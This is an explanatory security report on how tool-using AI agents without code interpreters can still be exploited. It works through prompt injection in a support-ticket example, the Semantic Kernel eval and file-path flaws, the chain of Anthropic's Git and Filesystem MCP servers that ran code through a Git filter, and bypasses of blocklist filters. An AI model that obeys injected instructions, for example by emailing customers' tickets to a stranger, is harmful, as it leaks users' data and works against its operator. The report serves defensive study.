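# Execution surfaces and threat models for tool-using AI agents without code execution

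## What still runs when an agent has no code interpreter

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses a tool call, reads the result, and repeats until it has finished a task. Some agents have a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs the model writes, which is dangerous because anyone who can influence the model can influence those programs. Many other agents have only narrower tools, such as searching a set of documents, reading a file, fetching a web page or sending an email. This section examines what software still runs on behalf of these agents and whether an attacker could use it.

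A good deal of software still runs when an agent has no code interpreter, and an attacker can often influence what it does. When the model makes a tool call, it writes structured text containing a tool's name and arguments, which ordinary software then reads and carries out. That software opens files, builds database queries, starts processes and contacts servers, usually with credentials that never enter the model's context. An *execution surface* is any component that runs on the agent's behalf and whose behaviour an attacker's input can influence.

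Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Even when an agent has a code interpreter, the model only emits text, and a separate program runs it. Agents with and without a code interpreter therefore differ only in what the receiving software does with the text, and nobody can determine that from the model.

### An example agent

A hypothetical but ordinary customer-support agent for a retailer has four tools, none of which is a code interpreter. It can search a knowledge base of help articles, read a support ticket and its attachments, fetch a web address such as a courier's tracking page, and send email from the support mailbox.

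The retailer hosts the agent process, meaning the program that contains the loop, holds the keys and dispatches tool calls. The process runs in a container on a cloud machine, under an operating-system account called `agent`. The search tool is a function inside that process. The other three tools run in *tool servers*, separate programs that offer tools to agents and carry out their calls. The ticket server and the fetch server run in the same container as the agent process. An outside vendor runs the email server on its own machines. A support worker gives the agent its tasks and reads its answers on a web page.

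### How tool servers connect

The agent process and the tool servers communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for such communication.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the agent, which here is the agent process. It creates a separate client for each tool server. In the July 2026 version, every request is self-contained and includes its own protocol version and list of capabilities. A client may first query what a server supports, and it then sends tool calls as needed. A server can also respond to a call by requesting more input, which can include having the host send a prompt to the model. The client passes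 on the request, collects the model's reply and sends the original call again. A server's text therefore reaches the model through tool results, these requests and the server's tool descriptions.

MCP's design keeps the full conversation with the host. Each server should receive only what it needs and should not see into other servers. But the host must enforce this, and the NSA warns that clients may share information freely with several servers at once. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the MCP specification states that the protocol can create "arbitrary data access and code execution paths" and cannot itself enforce its safety principles.

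Whether a tool server is local or remote matters a lot for security. A local server is usually launched over STDIO. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules for this mode, the client starts the server as a child process, writes messages to its standard input, one per line, and reads the replies from its standard output. If the server dies unexpectedly, the client should restart it. Connecting to a local server this way therefore means running a program. The protocol's *Security Policy* says that the client and server may have equivalent privileges, that a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution because someone started it, and that the transport "is not a sandbox" (an enforced boundary on what a program can read, write, run and contact).

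One library setting can determine whether the new process also receives the agent process's keys. Programs often keep keys in environment variables, named values that a child process may inherit from its parent. By default, ExMCP, an MCP library for Elixir, passes on only a small approved set of these variables, but it offers full inheritance for deployments that the operator trusts. This default is sensible, but it protects the keys only partially when both processes run as `agent`, because Linux normally lets a process read the starting environment of another process under the same account.

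A remote server puts no new process on the retailer's machine, but the retailer can't see what the server does, and the server holds credentials in a place the retailer doesn't control. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that an MCP server is a web API (an interface through which programs call one another over the web), that it accepts requests from any client able to send them, and that it can have the same flaws as any other API. An attacker who can reach the email server may therefore not need to manipulate the model.

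### One call, step by step

A customer writes in about a lost parcel, and a hosted helpdesk service files the message as ticket 4812. A support worker asks the agent to handle the ticket.

**Model output.** The model runs on its provider's machines, under the provider's accounts. It has no access to the retailer's files or keys, only to the conversation and tool definitions that the agent process sent. It outputs a block that names the ticket tool and gives 4812 as the argument, and the response includes a marker showing that the model stopped for a tool call.

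**Parsing.** The agent process, running as `agent`, decodes the block. The sample code in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses a few lines to decode the arguments, compare the tool's name with the known names, and raise an error if none matches. The model's text is now a value inside a running program that holds several credentials.

**Validation.** Also in the agent process, a schema specifies each tool's arguments and their types. OpenAI's strict mode makes calls adhere to the schema, but a valid argument can still refer to something the agent shouldn't access. Ticket number 4813 is as valid as 4812, even if that ticket belongs to somebody else, and an address on the retailer's internal network is a valid string for the fetch tool. OpenAI's guide advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. The guide presents this as good interface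 design, but it also improves security. If the application supplies the number of the ticket that the worker opened, text in the conversation can't change it.

**Permission and dispatch.** Some agent processes check the call against a policy at this point. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a check that allows a call, denies it or asks a person. It applies a fixed set of prohibitions first, then restrictions for the current run, then the operator's rules and those of the active mode. It also refuses malformed calls and unknown tools. A known tool that no rule covers still runs unless its metadata requires confirmation, so the check's effectiveness depends on the rules people have written. Once the call passes, the client writes it to the ticket server's standard input.

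**The tool's own code.** The ticket server also runs as `agent`. It builds a web request to the helpdesk, attaches an OAuth token (a credential that lets one service act in another on a user's behalf without that user's password), and saves any attachments to a folder. The argument, inert until this step, becomes part of a web address, and an attachment's name becomes part of a file path. In other tools, an argument may become part of a database query, an email recipient or an option for a command-line program. Whether an attacker can exploit the argument depends on how carefully the tool's author handled the conversion.

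**The outside service.** The helpdesk runs on another company's machines. It checks that the token is valid and returns whatever the token covers. In this design, the token covers every ticket because the retailer issued one token for the whole support desk.

The ticket server passes the reply to the agent process, which adds it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The customer wrote most of the text in that reply. The NSA recommends treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next stage, even when the tool has passed review.

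After a few more rounds, the model produces an answer, and the worker's browser shows it. The browser runs on the worker's computer, under the worker's account, with a logged-in session. If the page renders formatted text, the browser may request images from addresses the model wrote, and a carelessly built page may even run a script.

The table sets out the whole agent. The metadata service it lists is an address inside a cloud machine that gives programs running there information and access tokens.

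| Component | Where it runs, and as whom | Files and network it reaches | Credentials it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Provider's machines and accounts | None of the retailer's | None of the retailer's |
| Agent process, with the search tool | Retailer's container, as `agent` | Application files, attachments folder; model provider, article database, email server, internal network, metadata service | Model provider key, database password, helpdesk token, access token for the email server |
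| Ticket server | Same container, as `agent` | Same files and network; its task needs only the attachments folder and the helpdesk | Helpdesk token, plus anything inherited |
| Fetch server | Same container, as `agent` | Same files and network; its task needs only the public web | None of its own, plus anything inherited |
| Helpdesk | Helpdesk company's machines and accounts | All of the retailer's tickets | Its own |
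| Email server | Vendor's machines and accounts | Vendor's files; mail provider | OAuth token for the support mailbox |
| Browser page | Worker's computer and account | Any address the page lets it load | Worker's logged-in session |

The retailer could instead use tools that run on another company's servers, such as Anthropic's web search and web fetch. A fetch would then leave from Anthropic's network, where the retailer's internal addresses don't lead to the retailer's systems. But several such calls can run before the retailer's application receives any response, so a permission check in the agent process would come too late to stop them.

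### What a container isolates

A container is an isolated environment for processes. It normally shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, through which every program reaches files, memory and the network. Docker, the best-known container software, creates namespaces and control groups for each container it starts. Namespaces give the processes inside their own view of the system, so that they don't see those outside. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time they can use.

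The kernel underneath is still shared. gVisor, an open-source isolation project, describes a program confined in this way as "only one system call away from host compromise", where a system call is a program's request to the kernel. That slightly overstates the risk, since the attacker also needs a kernel bug for the call to trigger, and gVisor is presenting an alternative. But sharing a kernel does expose the host to such bugs. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but uses more memory and takes longer to start. gVisor places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the workload and the real one.

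The kernel is probably the smaller worry for the support agent, because most of what an attacker would want is already inside the container or reachable through a single permitted request. The agent process and the two local tool servers share an account, files and network access, and the container does not isolate them from one another. It also exposes whatever the operator configured it to, such as host folders, keys in environment variables and connections to internal systems. gVisor's own documentation acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a sandboxed program keeps the access the sandbox was given. Its *Security Model* adds that an attacker does not need to break out of a container if an exploitable service is reachable over the network from inside. The container therefore does little to protect the support mailbox, although it does protect the cloud machine and its other tenants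 from the agent.

### Prompt injection, confused deputies and ambient authority

*Prompt injection* is text that an attacker puts in material the model reads to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. Suppose the lost-parcel ticket contains a paragraph telling the assistant to email other customers' tickets to an outside address. The model receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's paragraph as one stream of text, so it may follow the paragraph. If it does, the email call is well-formed and no software has malfunctioned. For this reason, Jin and colleagues do not count natural-language instructions as a reliable security boundary.

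Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 by planting instructions in repository files. Without a defence, the agent behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs. This shows that the failure doesn't require unusual conditions, but ten runs of one home-made scenario on an older model are weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere. Goel's agent also had a shell, which the support agent lacks.

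A *confused deputy* is a program with legitimate authority that an attacker tricks into using that authority for someone else. The ticket server's token opens every ticket. If text from one customer leads the agent to request another customer's ticket, the server will fetch it, and the helpdesk will receive a valid token from a known client. The server has little basis for refusing because it cannot determine which user a request is for. Schneider explains in *Why MCP security is different* that MCP does not inherently carry the user's identity from the host to the server.

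*Ambient authority* means the permissions a program has because of where it runs, whatever the request. The fetch server needs only public web pages. But it runs on a cloud machine, so unless the operator has blocked the route, it can also reach the metadata service, which may return a token for the retailer's cloud account. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns of a related case, in which a malicious tool server directs an MCP client to the metadata service's address while the client is looking up how to log in.

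Goel describes an agent by its model, tools, environment and privileges, and says the risk comes from privileges that exceed what the task requires and accompany each tool call. In the support agent, the excess is everything in the fetch server's row of the table except the public web.

### Three meanings of "no code execution"

When a vendor or developer says that an agent has no code execution, they may mean any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

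The weakest claim is that the agent has no interpreter tool. This is true of the support agent, and anyone can check it by reading the list of tools. The claim covers only the agent's configuration, not what the code behind the four tools does.

A stronger claim is that no tool leads to a shell, the program that takes typed commands and runs them. The list of tools isn't enough to verify this, because a tool may use a shell internally. A fetch tool might, for example, pass the address to a command-line downloader. Verifying the claim requires reading the code of each tool and the libraries it uses. Even then, ruling out a shell removes only part of the danger. One program can start another without a shell, and the second program may interpret an attacker's text as one of its options, which is called argument injection. A program can also evaluate text as code inside its own process. The NSA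 classifies arbitrary code execution in MCP systems under four standard categories of software weakness, two for injected commands and two for text that a program treats as code.

The strongest claim is that no component on the map provides a path from text the model controls to the execution of that text. This is the only one of the claims that is a security property, because it limits what an attacker can do, while the weaker claims describe what the developer installed. It must also cover paths made up of several harmless-looking steps. Goel describes an agent that reads a file, processes it and writes the output, a combination that lets whoever controls the input write files of their choosing. If another program later loads such a file as a script or as settings, the attacker's text has run, even though no tool ran it. The property does not prevent the attack in the injected ticket above,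 because emailing tickets to a stranger requires no code execution.

Someone has to show that the property holds, which is laborious because it means showing that no path exists. They have to go through the map row by row, checking what the receiving code turns each argument into and whether the result could ever be a command, an expression to evaluate, a file that something else will load, or an instruction to start a process. They have to check again when a tool or library has a new version. An operator who hasn't done this can honestly say only that they know of no such path. The search tool is a good place to start because it looks like the most harmless of the four, yet a search tool in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building agents, turned out to run commands.

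## A search tool that ran commands: Microsoft Semantic Kernel

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building AI agents. It connects a model to tools and parses and dispatches the model's tool calls, so developers don't have to write that code. In May 2026, security researchers at Microsoft published an account of two flaws they had found in it. They demonstrated one, listed as CVE-2026-26030 in a public catalogue of software flaws, on an agent built to search a list of hotels by city. A single prompt made this agent start the Windows calculator on the machine that hosted it. Researchers use the calculator as a harmless stand-in, since an attacker who can start it can usually start other programs. The flaw therefore allowed *remote code execution*, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine.

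### From a city name to a running program

The researchers kept the hotel records in Semantic Kernel's in-memory vector store. A vector store holds each record alongside a list of numbers representing its meaning, so a program can find records similar to a query. This one keeps everything in the agent process's memory instead of a separate database. The researchers gave the model a search function that takes a city as its argument.

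When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model writes a tool call with "Paris" as the city. The framework discards hotels in other cities and then compares the remaining records with the query. The flaw was in the discarding step. The framework wrote a small Python function as text, with the model's value between quotation marks:

`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

A lambda is an unnamed function consisting of a single expression. This one takes a record, `x`, and checks whether its city is Paris. The framework passed the text to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, and used the result to filter the records.

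Python treated "Paris" as data only because it was in quotation marks. The framework did not sanitise the value, so one containing a quotation mark could end the quoted text early, and Python would treat whatever followed as code. Microsoft compares this to early web applications, in which developers put visitors' input straight into database queries.

The malicious value was still a valid string, so a schema check would have accepted it.

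The attacker's code ran inside the agent process, with that process's permissions. If the retailer's support agent searched its help articles this way, an attacker would get every credential the process holds, without leaving the container.

### Which agents were exposed

According to Microsoft's researchers, the attacker needs a way to influence the agent's input, such as a chat box or a document the model will read. The agent must also have a search plugin backed by the in-memory store in its default configuration.

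The researchers do not estimate how many agents met both conditions. Semantic Kernel's GitHub star count (more than 27,000) is a poor guide to exposure. An in-memory store normally loses its contents when the process stops, so it suits prototypes better than live services, and Microsoft's suggested workaround was to avoid using it in production.

But some applications were exposed without any prompt injection. *GitHub* (2026), a March advisory from Microsoft, covers applications that let users submit filter text directly. An attacker could send such an application a crafted filter without having to deceive a model.

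MITRE's catalogue entry for the flaw, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), lists versions of the Python package before 1.39.4 as affected and gives a severity score of 10 out of 10. Microsoft's advisory gives 9.9 from the same ratings, which matches the standard formula. Those ratings are for an attacker with an ordinary user account. The formula would yield 10 if no account were necessary, and Microsoft's advisory also states that the attacker need not sign in.

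Microsoft fixed the vulnerability in version 1.39.4. That version came out on 10 February 2026, nine days before the catalogue entry, according to *CVE-2026-26030*, an analysis by the cloud-security company Wiz. Operators therefore had about three months to upgrade before Microsoft's researchers explained the mechanism in detail.

### Why three checks failed

The framework's developers had anticipated the danger and added three protections that applied before a filter ran, but the researchers' prompt bypassed all of them.

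One was a check on syntactic form. The framework parsed the text into a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure, and accepted only a lambda, so import statements and class definitions were excluded. But a lambda's single expression can call other functions, and those can do almost anything. The researchers' code was inside a valid lambda, so it passed this check.

The framework also searched the tree for forbidden names, such as `eval`, `exec` and `open`, but the researchers used names that weren't on the list. The search missed one of the ways Python code can refer to an attribute, although the researchers didn't need to use that gap.

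Finally, the framework ran the filter without Python's built-in functions. Removing them left other routes to dangerous operations, because Python values are linked to their types, and those types to others. Code can start from an ordinary value and follow these links to parts of the running program that the developers meant to put out of reach.

Both the list of names and the removal of built-ins fail if the developers miss a single dangerous operation or a single way of writing one. Microsoft's researchers call such blocklists inherently fragile in a language as flexible as Python. The check on form was an allowlist, but it was too coarse because it required a particular outer form without restricting what was inside it.

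Blocklists have failed in much the same way outside Python. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) covers a survey of coding and computer-use agents by the security company Adversa AI. These agents do have a shell, and they filter commands before running them. Adversa AI bypassed the filters in ten of the eleven agents. The filters compared the command's text with known patterns, but the shell rewrites that text before acting on it, so a destructive command could look harmless to the filter. Filters that split commands into parts did better but still missed some types of bypass. Only Continue, which evaluates commands in several stages, blocked everything the researchers tried.

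### What the fix permits

Microsoft's fix mostly reverses the earlier approach. The framework now accepts only listed kinds of code element, such as comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic and fixed values. It accepts calls only to listed functions, and the only bare name it allows is the lambda's parameter, `x`.

An allowlist is feasible because a hotel filter needs very little of Python. The developers can list everything a filter legitimately does, but they could never list everything an attacker might try. An omission is also less harmful than it would be in a blocklist, where it may let an attacker run code. In an allowlist, it makes a legitimate search fail, and somebody reports it.

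The fix still includes one blocklist. A filter has to read attributes such as `x.city`, so the framework allows attribute access in general and blocks the attributes its developers consider dangerous. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), a copy of the original advisory, links to a code change that blocks "dangerous attribute names". The blocklist leaves some of the old weakness in place, although an attacker would now also have to get past the other restrictions. A stricter design would allow only the fields that the records have.

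Microsoft's researchers also don't mention any change to how the framework inserts the value into the text. If it still does so without escaping quotation marks, an attacker might be able to use the permitted boolean logic to make a filter match every record. This could expose one customer's records to another in a store that relies on the filter to separate them. A more thorough fix would be to compare each record's city with the model's value directly, without ever turning the value into code, as database programmers do when they send a query and its values separately.

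An application can also use an allowlist for the values themselves, checking a city against the cities in its records or a file path against a permitted folder. This doesn't work for free text, such as a search phrase, because any value might be legitimate. In that case, the developer has to make sure no later step treats the text as code.

### A file transfer out of the sandbox

The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, affected agents that did have a code interpreter. Semantic Kernel includes a plugin that runs the model's Python code in a sandbox on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The sandbox has its own file system, and code in it can't access the machine that hosts the agent. The plugin's upload and download functions run on that host machine and move files between it and the sandbox.

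In the version for .NET, Microsoft's platform for languages such as C#, a developer had accidentally marked the download function as a tool. The framework therefore offered it to the model, along with an argument that set where on the host to save the file. The function did not restrict that location.

An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent create a malicious file in the sandbox and then download it to the host's Windows Startup folder. The file would run on the host the next time the user signed in. The attacker would not have to break the sandbox's isolation, because a function on the host transfers the file out of the sandbox.

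The upload function in both the .NET and Python versions accepted any path on the host, so an injected instruction could copy private files, such as login keys, into the sandbox.

Microsoft removed the mark that exposed the download function to the model. For developers who call the function from their own code, it added a check that resolves the path to its full form and compares it with a list of permitted folders. Microsoft added similar checks for uploads, but developers have to switch them on.

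MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) also gives this flaw a score of 10, and lists the .NET version as fixed from 1.71.0. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592* adds that versions of the Python package before 1.39.3 were affected. An early copy of the catalogue entry, which Lutra Security (2026) published under the same title, lists 1.70.0 as the fixed .NET version. Anyone who relied on that copy may have stopped at 1.70.0 and still need to upgrade to 1.71.0.

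The download flaw gave an attacker less than the hotel-search flaw did, only the ability to write a file. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026), a newsletter article on framework flaws, points out that whether this leads to running code depends on the host and where the file is written. A Linux server has no Windows start-up folder, though it may have other places from which programs load scripts or settings. Anthropic's Git and Filesystem tool servers, covered in the next section, show how combining a file write with such a place can work without any interpreter.

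The two flaws show that the presence of an interpreter is a poor guide to where the security boundary lies. The agent with an interpreter ran the model's code in a sandbox that held, while the hotel agent had no interpreter and ran an attacker's code directly in the agent process. The security of both agents depended on the host code that received values from the model. The boundary should have been the point where the framework inserted the city value into a program in the hotel agent, and the function that wrote files to the host in the agent with the sandbox.

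An operator therefore can't locate the boundary from a description of the tools. The hotel search was provided deliberately but had an undocumented ability to run code, and the download function was exposed as a tool by accident. To find the download function, an operator would have to inspect the tool definitions that the agent process sends to the model.

### Is the model a security boundary?

Microsoft's researchers conclude that "your LLM is not a security boundary", and that developers must treat any argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. A security boundary here means something that enforces a rule regardless of its input.

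The repairs support this claim, because Microsoft fixed both flaws without changing any model. In the patched versions, even a model that fully follows the attacker's instructions can't run code through these routes. An operator who relied on a better-behaved model instead would need it to resist every attempt, which models don't do. *The Runtime Is the Bug* cites Narek Maloyan and Dmitry Namiot's review of 78 studies, which reports success rates above 85 per cent for prompt-injection attacks that adapt to the defence. That rate won't hold for every agent, but an attacker who can retry can succeed with a far lower one.

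Some attacks bypass the model altogether, as in the applications that accept filter text from users. Forkast, a news site, describes another example in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. An authenticated caller could place a tool call in a request, and the service would run it even though no model had produced it. Safeguards inside the model could not have stopped this. Amazon deployed a fix before 31 July 2026.

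Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, places more of the blame on models. After staging attacks on agents built with the frameworks CrewAI and AutoGen, it concluded that the risks lie in models' limited resistance to prompt injection and in misconfigured or vulnerable tools, "not in any specific framework". That is true of many attacks, including the earlier example of the emailed tickets, in which no software malfunctions. But it is too generous to frameworks in general. Semantic Kernel's own code contained both of the flaws above, and other researchers have since found flaws in CrewAI and AutoGen.

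Microsoft's claim is sound as a rule for developers, but a model's resistance can still help. If the model had refused to put strange text in the city argument, the hotel attack would have failed on that attempt. Microsoft also recommends filters that detect prompt injection, along with monitoring of the host. The researchers do not report how often their prompt succeeded, and they used a model running locally, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but not how reliable it would be against other models.

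The researchers go too far when they say the model "isn't the issue" because it behaves as designed. A model that follows a stranger's instructions is not doing what its operator wants, even if its tool call is valid. Software can ensure that a city name is never run as code, but it often can't determine whether the user wanted to send a given email to a valid address, so the model's judgement still matters there.

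### Similar flaws in other frameworks

The next article from Microsoft's researchers, published in June (Microsoft, 2026), concerned AutoGen Studio, a prototyping interface for Microsoft's AutoGen framework. If a browsing agent ran on the same machine as AutoGen Studio and opened an attacker's web page, a script in the page could connect to AutoGen Studio and make it start a program of the attacker's choice. AutoGen Studio accepted the connection because it came from the same machine, and it skipped authentication for that type of connection. It then launched the program named in the request as if it were a tool server.

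The browsing agent could do this with only a tool that rendered web pages and ran their scripts, without an interpreter. Microsoft fixed the problem during development, and the affected component never reached a release on PyPI, the main repository of Python packages. Only developers who had built AutoGen Studio from source during a certain period were exposed.

Microsoft does not appear to have published the promised article on third-party frameworks. In January, before the series began, Microsoft (2026) used a flaw in one such framework, LangChain Core (CVE-2025-68664), to illustrate the risks of the software that agents depend on.

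Other researchers have since done much of this work. *The Runtime Is the Bug* describes eleven flaws in six frameworks, which Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The frameworks were LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit. Most of the flaws were of types that long predate AI agents, such as path traversal, in which a crafted file path makes a program reach outside its intended folder.

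The LangGraph case closely resembles the hotel search. LangGraph saves an agent's state so that the agent can resume later, and an application could let users filter this history. The framework inserted part of the user's filter into the text of a database query, so an attacker could make the database return a fabricated saved state, again without needing to deceive a model. LangGraph could then run the attacker's code while converting that state back into working objects. Check Point reports that patches are available and that the attack required a self-hosted deployment with user-controlled filters. LangChain's managed platform was not affected.

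In Microsoft Agent Framework, the attack did begin with prompt injection. One user's injected text could place malicious data in a saved session, which would run as code on the server when another user rewound that session. Microsoft hardened the framework and paid a $10,000 bounty, but issued no CVE number because the framework was not yet generally available. Operators who search only the CVE catalogue will therefore miss this flaw.

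Forkast reports a flaw even more similar to the hotel flaw in Langroid, another agent framework, which also passed text to `eval` and left Python's built-in functions available. These cases make it unlikely that only Semantic Kernel's team made this kind of mistake. They don't show how common such flaws are, because researchers usually report only on frameworks in which they find one.

### Exploitation outside the laboratory

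There is no public evidence that anyone has exploited either Semantic Kernel flaw in a real attack. In February 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation of either flaw in the CVE catalogue. Microsoft's March advisory on the hotel-search flaw lists it as not exploited and rates exploitation as unlikely.

These assessments predate the detailed account that the researchers published in May, along with a downloadable practice version of the vulnerable hotel agent. They also depend on somebody having noticed an attack. The most useful evidence would be on the host, such as an agent process suddenly starting a command-line program, and an operator who doesn't monitor such events might never find out. Microsoft therefore advises operators to search their records for the whole time they ran a vulnerable version. Upgrading fixes the vulnerability, but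 it doesn't remove an intruder or invalidate stolen keys.

Attackers have also compromised Microsoft Agent Framework through its Python package, `agent-framework`. On 17 November 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that the first was uploaded at 20:35 UTC and the second at 21:08, and that both were gone by 21:30. The package has about 41,000 downloads a week.

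Each version installed a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even if the program never uses the framework. The file stole credentials, and *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) lists tokens for Azure, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions among its targets. On the day of the attack, Read and colleagues at Wiz had not confirmed how the attacker published the versions. The attack required no prompt, tool call or model, so an agent limited to searching hotels would have been as exposed as one with a code interpreter.

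## File tools that together ran code: Anthropic's Git and Filesystem servers

Git is a program that records successive versions of the files in a folder, which is then called a repository. Anthropic maintains a Git tool server, `mcp-server-git`, which gives agents narrow tools for working with repositories, such as comparing two versions or staging a file (marking it for inclusion in the next version). Anthropic's Filesystem server gives agents tools for reading and writing files. Neither server offers a code interpreter, but an attacker could use the two together to run commands on the machine that hosted them.

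*How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, describes the attack and three flaws in the Git server. An attacker could exploit all three through prompt injection, by placing text in a project's README file, a bug report or a web page.

### What each flaw allowed alone

An operator could start the Git server with a setting that named the one repository the agent should use. But every tool call also included a repository path, and the server used that path without checking it against the setting. Tool calls could therefore operate on any other repository the server process could access (GitLab, *CVE-2025-68145*, 2025). An attacker could read another project's history into the model's context or alter that project with the server's other tools.

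CVE-2025-68143 affected a tool that created repositories. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), the tool accepted any folder the server could access. Creating a repository left existing files unchanged but made the folder available to the server's other tools, which worked only on repositories. An attacker could turn a folder of login keys into a repository and have the agent read the keys through the Git tools. This would put the keys in the model's context, but the attacker would still need another tool, such as the support agent's email tool, to get them out.

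An attacker could also use the same tool to delete files by switching branches, which are parallel lines of versions that Git keeps. When Git switches to another branch, it removes from the folder any files that the new branch lacks. Git would keep a copy of the deleted file in its records, but a program that needed the file would no longer find it.

CVE-2025-68144 is an argument injection vulnerability. Command-line programs conventionally treat an argument that starts with a hyphen as an option. The server's comparison tool expected the name of a version, such as `main`, but passed whatever the model supplied straight to Git, which treated any value that looked like an option as one. One of Git's options saves the result of a comparison to a file, so an attacker could overwrite any file the server could write to. The result was usually empty, so Cyata describes the effect as deleting files.

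An operator might reasonably have let the agent use the comparison tool without asking for confirmation, because comparing two versions shouldn't change anything. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) reports that the tool for switching branches had the same fault. The repaired server rejects values that start with a hyphen, then checks that the value refers to something in the repository. The second check is stronger because it works as an allowlist.

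### How writing a file became running a command

Every Git repository has a hidden folder containing Git's records and a configuration file. Some settings in this file name a command for Git to run. One kind defines a filter, which Git's documentation describes as a command that converts a file's content when Git stages the file or restores a saved version to the working folder. Developers use filters for tasks such as tidying a file's layout. Anyone who can write to the configuration file can choose the command, and Git will run it the next time it stages a matching file.

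The Git server had no tool for writing a configuration file, so the attacker needed one from elsewhere. The Filesystem server had such a tool, as did AI code editors such as Cursor and Windsurf. Cyata says that most setups had at least one of these enabled at the time. An attacker could use the repository-creation tool to set up a repository in a folder that the file tool could write to, and then use the file tool to define a filter. A call to stage a file would then make Git run the filter. None of these calls was a request to run a program, and the file tool worked exactly as described.

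Cyata's researchers first considered hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at set moments, such as just before it saves a version. Hooks didn't work because the script file must have permission to execute, and neither the Filesystem server nor the editors set that permission. Filters avoid this problem because Git passes a filter's command directly to the shell, so no file needs the permission.

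An attacker can't get the same result by publishing a repository with a malicious filter in its configuration. According to Git's *docs*, cloning, the usual way to copy a repository, does not copy its configuration or hooks, so it is generally safe to clone a stranger's project and look through it. The docs also warn against running Git in a repository whose hidden folder came from an untrusted source. A hidden folder that an agent filled on an attacker's instructions is untrusted in this sense, even though it is on the operator's own disk.

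The danger was well known before agents existed. GitHub's *Vulnerability announced* describes how a malicious project could make Git overwrite its own configuration file on Windows and Mac computers, and so run commands. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) describes how one user of a shared computer could plant a configuration file in a folder above another user's work. Git now refuses by default to run in a repository that belongs to a different account. That check does not help when the Git server and the file tool run under the same account, as the local tool servers in the support agent's container do.

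Anthropic fixed the flaws in the Git server, but Git still treats its configuration the same way. If an operator lets a file tool write to the hidden folder of the repository that the Git server is meant to use, an injected instruction can probably still define a filter there and trigger it. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* repeats Cyata's remark to The Register that each server might look safe in isolation but that the two form a "toxic combination". That description fits the patched Git server better than the unpatched one, which was unsafe even in isolation because of the three flaws.

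The Filesystem server restricts file access to permitted folders, but this defence has also failed. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists a flaw in which the server checked only whether a requested path began with the text of a permitted path, so permission for a folder named `help` would also cover a neighbouring folder named `help-private`. Red Hat describes this flaw, CVE-2025-53110, as one of a group that let attackers escape the file restrictions and run code on the host.

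### When a set of tools amounts to code execution

In general, a tool that writes data gives an agent the equivalent of code execution if any program treats that data as instructions. That program doesn't have to be one of the agent's tools, and in the Semantic Kernel download flaw it was Windows.

Start-up files are the most common example. Many programs run the commands in a start-up file when they open. If an agent edits the start-up file of a user's terminal to include a command that prints "Good morning", the greeting will appear the next time the user opens a terminal. Scheduled jobs work similarly, but nobody has to open anything. A server reads a list of jobs and runs each at its set time, so an agent that can edit the list can have the server write the date to a log at midnight, after the agent has stopped.

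A less obvious case is a reporting program that fills in a template and evaluates any expression it finds between special markers. If an agent writes "2 + 2" between the markers and the finished report contains "4", the program has run the agent's text as code. How much an attacker could do depends on the template language. Some allow only arithmetic and inserting names, while others allow calls to almost any function.

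Agents can also write their own instructions in this sense. Willison's list includes Amp, a coding agent that an attacker could trick into changing its own configuration and then running commands. Amp's developers have fixed this.

Under this rule, a file-writing tool can act as a code interpreter only if three conditions hold. First, the attacker must be able to write where the other program looks. A message on Git's mailing list, *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*, gives the example of `perf`, a Linux tool for measuring performance. It once read a settings file from the user's current folder, but now reads settings only from the user's home folder and a system folder, so a file tool confined to a project folder can no longer influence it. Second, the program must accept what the tool writes. The hooks failed because they did not meet this condition. Third, the instructions must be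 able to do something useful to an attacker, which a settings file that only chooses colours cannot.

The support agent's ticket server saves attachments to a folder. If no program loads anything from that folder, and the server can't write outside it, then saving attachments is not code execution. A tool that can write anywhere in a user's home folder nearly always allows code execution, because start-up files are kept there. If the program that reads the data runs in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it and no network access, the attacker gets code execution but gains little from it.

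An operator can't apply the rule by assessing each tool separately, because the program that reads the data may be another tool, part of the operating system or software a colleague recently installed. The operator has to check which programs read from each place a tool can write to, and those programs can change even when the tool stays the same.

### Six months from report to fix

On 24 June 2025, Cyata reported the unenforced folder limit and a way to read files through newly created repositories to Anthropic through HackerOne, a vulnerability-reporting service. The next day the report's status became "informative", a label for reports that need no immediate action. Cyata kept looking for more direct harm, and on 6 July it submitted the argument injection and the route to code execution. Anthropic reopened the report on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September.

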